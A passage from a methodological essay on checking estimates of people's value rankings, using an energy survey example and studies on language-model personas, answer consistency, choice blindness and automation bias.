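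Some of the model's mistakes would also be easy to make with the energy survey. It inferred that one participant didn't care whether his country was secure and stable, partly because the topic had never come up. It also counted a cheap but good kebab as evidence that another didn't care about wealth.

### Let participants choose between unlabelled estimates

Next, the researcher can show Bauke two estimated rankings, without saying which method produced each, and ask which he thinks describes him better. He may pick one even if both are poor estimates.

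Yun and colleagues had each participant compare charts in this way. In the final comparison, 15 of the 20 preferred the chart from their own questionnaire, and 5 (25 per cent) preferred the one from the model's answers. With so few people, the true share who would prefer the model's chart could be anywhere from about 9 to 49 per cent.

The five had some good reasons. One found that she had misread several questions about leadership. Another said she tended to choose answers in the middle of the scale, which she attributed to being Korean, and that she might give more opinionated answers if she took the survey again. A third felt the model did best on the questions where he had wanted to answer "it depends".

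The 75 per cent is hard to interpret because the chart those participants chose was based on their own earlier ratings. Their choice may show mainly that they still saw themselves the same way. In the energy survey, Bauke would compare rankings from, say, the choice-based and combined methods. This comparison is fairer because he would have supplied neither ranking himself. He should still be able to answer "neither". One of Yun and colleagues' participants felt torn because only one chart gave weight to loyalty and reliability, and a choice between whole charts doesn't record that kind of reaction.

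A blind comparison also needs estimates that ought to fail. Yun and colleagues included reversed charts, and in another task had participants rate four unlabelled answers to questions they had written themselves, such as "What does love mean to you?" A model wrote each answer in the role of a different persona. On a scale from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me), the averages were:

- 4.83 for a persona based on the participant's chats
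- 4.62 for one based on the participant's questionnaire
- 3.70 for one with random values
- 2.27 for one meant to be the participant's opposite

The persona with random values scored slightly above the middle of the scale, and some participants said its answers were general enough to fit any values. Without this baseline, a reader might take a score of 3.7 as partial success. The ratings also reflect both the content and the style of an answer, so some of the chat persona's small lead may come from copying the participant's style.

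### Ask the same questions again

A few weeks later, the researcher asks Bauke about the same pairs, still without showing him an estimate. If he reverses his answer on a pair, no fixed ranking can match both answers.

People may be less consistent than a researcher would expect. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave people more than a hundred everyday dilemmas, each with four actions that stood for different values. Five dilemmas appeared twice in the same session, with the actions reordered. The 47 participants who passed the attention checks picked the same action both times in 69.4 per cent of cases. Some of the changes were probably careless, and others may have happened because the actions seemed about equally good.

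The right interval before asking participants again depends on what the researcher wants to measure. Bauke may repeat an answer after ten minutes because he remembers it, and after a year he may have changed his mind. Testing two groups at different intervals, say one week and two months, would give some idea of how much memory and changes of mind affect the results. Nobody has measured how stable the energy survey's rankings are.

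### Score a method against the person's own consistency

Repeated answers can also help us judge a method's accuracy. If people repeat their answer 80 per cent of the time and a method matches 64 per cent of their answers, the method scores 64 divided by 80, or 0.80. The idea is that we shouldn't expect a method to predict people's answers much better than their own earlier answers do.

Joon Sung Park and colleagues made this kind of score well known in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a language model use the transcripts to answer survey questions as those people. On a large social survey, the model matched about 69 per cent of participants' answers, while participants matched about 81 per cent of their own answers two weeks later, giving a ratio of 0.85.

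Olivier Toubia and colleagues reported a similar result in 2025 for models of about 2,000 people. The models scored 72 per cent and the people themselves 82 per cent, a ratio of 0.88. But when Tianyi Peng, Toubia and colleagues tested models of the same panel in 19 new studies, the models' answers correlated on average at only about 0.2 with those of the people they represented. The results don't contradict each other, because the questions were different, but they show that a high ratio on one set of questions doesn't guarantee that a model can tell people apart on another.

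The ratio of 0.80 in the example could mislead, because methods that use no information about individuals can also have high ratios. A coin toss between two answers matches 50 per cent of the time, which gives a ratio of 0.63. If 70 per cent of people put self-determination first, a method that always gives that answer has a ratio of 0.88, higher than the method in the example. To guard against this, Park and colleagues included models given only a person's demographic details, which had a ratio of 0.71.

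A ratio of 1 isn't the maximum either. Suppose that Bauke has a settled ranking and gives it with probability q each time, slipping at random otherwise. He repeats his answer with probability q² + (1 − q)², and setting this to 0.80 gives a q of about 0.89. A method that always knew his settled ranking would match 89 per cent of his answers, for a ratio of 1.11. The method that matches 64 per cent would be right about his settled ranking only 68 per cent of the time:

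0.68 × 0.89 + 0.32 × 0.11 ≈ 0.64

So "80 per cent as good as the person" can mean 68 per cent accuracy on a question where guessing gets 50.

The ratio also makes a method look better when participants are inconsistent. Suppose villagers repeat 90 per cent of their answers and the method matches 63 per cent, while townspeople repeat 60 per cent and it matches 54 per cent. The ratios are 0.70 and 0.90, so the method looks better for the townspeople, even though matching 54 per cent of their answers is barely better than a coin toss. Researchers can avoid most of these problems by reporting both percentages alongside the ratio, as well as the score for always giving the most common answer.

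### Predict choices the method hasn't seen

If Anke puts self-determination above cost-effectiveness, knowing this should help predict choices that the method didn't use. The researcher could hide her points for two of the six options and predict which got more, or offer her a new choice, such as between the resident-owned solar field and the cheaper commercial one. Hiding the points for only one option won't work, because the points add up to 100 and the researcher could calculate the missing number from the other five.

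The new choice is a better test than the points for the two hidden options. Participants give those points in the same sitting as the rest, so a mood or a misunderstanding would affect them all.

The prediction also has to be more accurate than simpler ones. Most people may choose the resident-owned field, or the points for "residents do it themselves" may predict the choice without any ranking of values. If adding the estimated ranking doesn't improve on these simpler predictions, a good prediction gives little reason to believe the ranking.

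*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a program's predictions with how 40 people ranked possible actions in 11 household scenarios. The program predicts each person's ranking from their own ratings of six values, such as curiosity, security and fairness. It picked the person's first choice 46 per cent of the time, against 32 per cent for a version without the ratings, so the ratings helped. However, the participants had been asked to rank the actions with their stated values in mind, which probably made their choices fit their ratings better than everyday choices would. The program also starts from self-reported values, so the result doesn't show that anyone can infer values from choices or texts.

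People's stated values may match their choices less closely when they aren't asked to make the two match. Huang and colleagues compared questionnaire scores for ten values with how often participants picked actions representing those values, and report a correlation of 0.41. They appear to have compared averages for the whole group. If so, the correlation rests on only ten points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.3 to 0.8, and is weak evidence on whether an individual's stated values predict their choices.

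Some researchers have recently learned value systems from preferences but tested them on artificial agents. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, group agents with similar priorities. One criterion is how often the value system learned for a group ranks two courses of action as each member would. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also use simulations, one about firefighters and one about choosing routes through a road network.

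The researchers set the agents' priorities, so they can check whether an algorithm recovers those priorities. But both projects assume that an agent's preferences come from adding up how well an action serves each value, with a fixed weight for each, and people may not form preferences this way.

The energy survey would benefit from an idea in the project on societies, where agents say which course of action they prefer overall and which one serves each value better. Asking Bauke whether large-scale generation would be good or bad for the landscape would show what he believed about the options, which can only be guessed from the shared value-option matrix.

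### Participants make mistakes too

All these checks except prediction rely on what participants say about themselves, and psychologists have found several ways in which such statements go wrong.

People may give the answer that sounds best, as they may when they write a motivation. To test for this, the researcher can tell half of the participants that only the university will see individual answers and check whether they rank the values differently from the other half. Questions that state what the participant would have to give up also help, because it is easier to say that cooperation matters than to agree to give something up for it.

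People also defend choices they never made. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which they found more attractive. Sometimes the experimenter secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had picked it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of these switches, and some gave reasons that applied only to the face they had rejected. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg secretly reversed two statements in a questionnaire on moral issues after participants had marked how far they agreed. In the discussion afterwards, 69 per cent accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view.

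This phenomenon, called choice blindness, is a problem for a program that shows people an estimate and asks whether it is correct. If the program tells Bauke that he puts landscape first, he may agree and explain why fluently, but he might have done the same if it had said leadership. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence that a person held the preference before seeing the estimate. Participants did catch some of the switches, so choice blindness doesn't show that people have no preferences.

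Vague descriptions are especially easy to accept. In 1949, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave his students what they believed were individual personality sketches and asked how accurate they were. The average rating was about 4.3 out of 5, although every student had received the same text. Residents of Súdwest-Fryslân would probably also accept a description like "You value your independence but know when to work together." A statement like "You put self-determination above cooperation" is a better test because it would be wrong for many of them.

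### When a changed answer is a correction

Suppose Bauke first says that leadership matters more. The program then shows him its estimate, "landscape above leadership", with his sentence about the turbines as evidence, and he changes his answer. He may have noticed something true about himself, or he may have given in to an estimate because it was presented with confidence.

Yun and colleagues describe both possibilities. After reading the model's reasons, one participant realised that he had misunderstood some of the questionnaire items. His new answers correct those mistakes, so a researcher should trust them more than the old ones. A second participant had rated national security 5 out of 6, while the model, answering on his behalf, rated it 2 because he didn't really think about it. He replied, "Wait, this one is really true." But the subject had never come up in his chats, so the evidence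 didn't support the conclusion he accepted. Yun and colleagues treat this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

A third case is less clear. A participant had rated caring for nature at 5, and the model gave it 2. She thought the 2 was fair, because she cared about nature but wasn't doing much for it. If a person's values are shown by their choices, she had learned that nature mattered less to her than she thought. If values are what she would endorse on reflection, her first answer could still be right, and she had learned only that she wasn't living up to that value.

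To find out how often participants change their answers because of suggestion, the researcher can show some of them the method's ranking and others a random ranking, telling everyone only that it is a possible ranking. Suppose that, among participants whose first answer conflicts with the ranking they see, 40 per cent of those shown the method's ranking switch to it, and 35 per cent of those shown a random ranking do the same. Most of the switching then has nothing to do with the estimate being right. If only 5 per cent switch to the random ranking, participants are probably responding to something they recognise in the method's ranking.

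It also helps to ask participants why they changed their answer and to check the reason. Reasons such as "I misread the question" or "I forgot that the turbines would be near my village" are easy to verify. The researcher can then present the best case for the original answer and see whether the participant keeps the new one. Asking again a month later is useful but not conclusive, because a lasting change can begin with a mistake. In experiments that Strandberg and colleagues published in 2018, false feedback about people's political attitudes changed those attitudes, and the change was still detectable a week later.

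A new answer prompted by a suggestion may still become Bauke's own view if he thinks it over, hears the other side and acts on it. But it then reflects what he values now rather than when he first answered. The researcher should therefore score the methods against his first answer, corrected only for misunderstandings, and report the revised answer separately. Otherwise a persuasive program could raise its accuracy score by changing people's minds.

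### Combine sources with different faults

Bauke's answers, choices and texts can all mislead, but for different reasons. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod design, which makes use of such differences. The researcher measures at least two characteristics with at least two methods and examines the correlations between all the measurements.

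Suppose that 200 residents rate self-determination and cost-effectiveness in a questionnaire, and that the researcher also measures both values from new choices with stated costs. Suppose the correlations are:

- 0.50 between self-determination in the questionnaire and self-determination in the choices
- 0.10 between self-determination in the questionnaire and cost-effectiveness in the choices
- 0.35 between self-determination and cost-effectiveness within the questionnaire

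The 0.50 suggests that the two methods measure something in common. It is well above 0.10, so they aren't just measuring a general enthusiasm for values. The 0.35 is probably due in part to some people giving high ratings to everything. If it were 0.60, a resident's score would reflect the questionnaire more than the value, and the researcher should be wary of that score.

The design works only if the methods really differ. The motivation-based method and the evaluators used the same texts, so their agreement is closer to a correlation within one method than to a correlation between two methods. Interviewing the participants or giving them a new choice to make would add much more than having another person read the same texts.

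For this analysis, residents should also rate the values rather than rank them. Moving one value up a ranking pushes another down, so with five values the correlations between different values average about −0.25 even when the values are unrelated.

For an individual, a researcher can check which source disagrees with the others. If Bauke says that leadership comes first and chooses accordingly in two new decisions, his remark about the turbines was probably a condition he wanted the municipality to meet, and the text-based estimate is wrong. If his answer and his text point to landscape but his choices point to leadership, he may believe that a strong municipality is the best protection for the landscape. Simply going with the majority of the sources would miss this explanation, but asking him what he expected from each option would help to test it.

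### Ask evaluators to predict the participant's answer

Liscio and colleagues mention vicarious annotation, in which judges predict how someone else would answer, as one remedy for the subjectivity of outside judgement. They cite a 2023 study by Tharindu Weerasooriya and colleagues, who asked people of different political leanings whether online comments offended them and whether the comments would offend people of other leanings.

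In the energy survey, the evaluators would answer "What will Bauke say when we ask him?" instead of "How does Bauke rank these values?" This makes it somewhat clearer what they are judging, because they no longer have to decide what it means to value something. Bauke's answer could also prove their prediction wrong, but only if somebody then asks him.

Evaluators should also say how sure they are of each prediction. If an evaluator is right 85 per cent of the time when confident and 55 per cent otherwise, the researcher can use the confident predictions and ask the participants about the other cases.

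If Bauke would choose differently from how he answers, a correct prediction of his choice will not match his answer. The researcher can therefore ask evaluators to predict both his answer and his choice, and score the first against what he says and the second against what he does.

### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A method matches the evaluators | Informed readers find its rankings plausible | Whether the participants would agree |
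| A method matches answers given before participants see any estimate | It predicts how participants describe their own rankings | Whether they choose accordingly |
| Participants prefer one unlabelled estimate | They recognise themselves in it more than in the alternative | Whether either estimate is right |
| Participants repeat their answers later | Their stated rankings are fairly stable | Whether any method finds them |
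| A method has a high ratio to the repeat rate | It comes close to matching answers as often as people repeat them | Whether it can tell individuals apart |
| A ranking improves the prediction of new choices | It contains information about what people will do | Why they do it |
| A participant accepts an estimate after seeing it | The participant is willing to endorse it now | Whether he held that ranking before |
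| An algorithm recovers the values of simulated agents | It works if people behave as the simulation assumes | Whether they do |
| Evaluators correctly predict participants' answers | They can estimate answers for similar people with similar material | How they would do with other people or less material |

A study that estimates people's values should report:

- what counts as a correct ranking, with the exact question participants answered
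- how it chose the participants and the pairs of values, and how many declined or couldn't answer
- whether participants answered before or after they saw an estimate
- how often each method matched them, next to the score for always giving the most common answer
- how often participants repeated their own answers, and after how long
- how well the estimates predicted choices that the method hadn't used
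- how many participants changed their answers after seeing an estimate, and how many did so after seeing a random one
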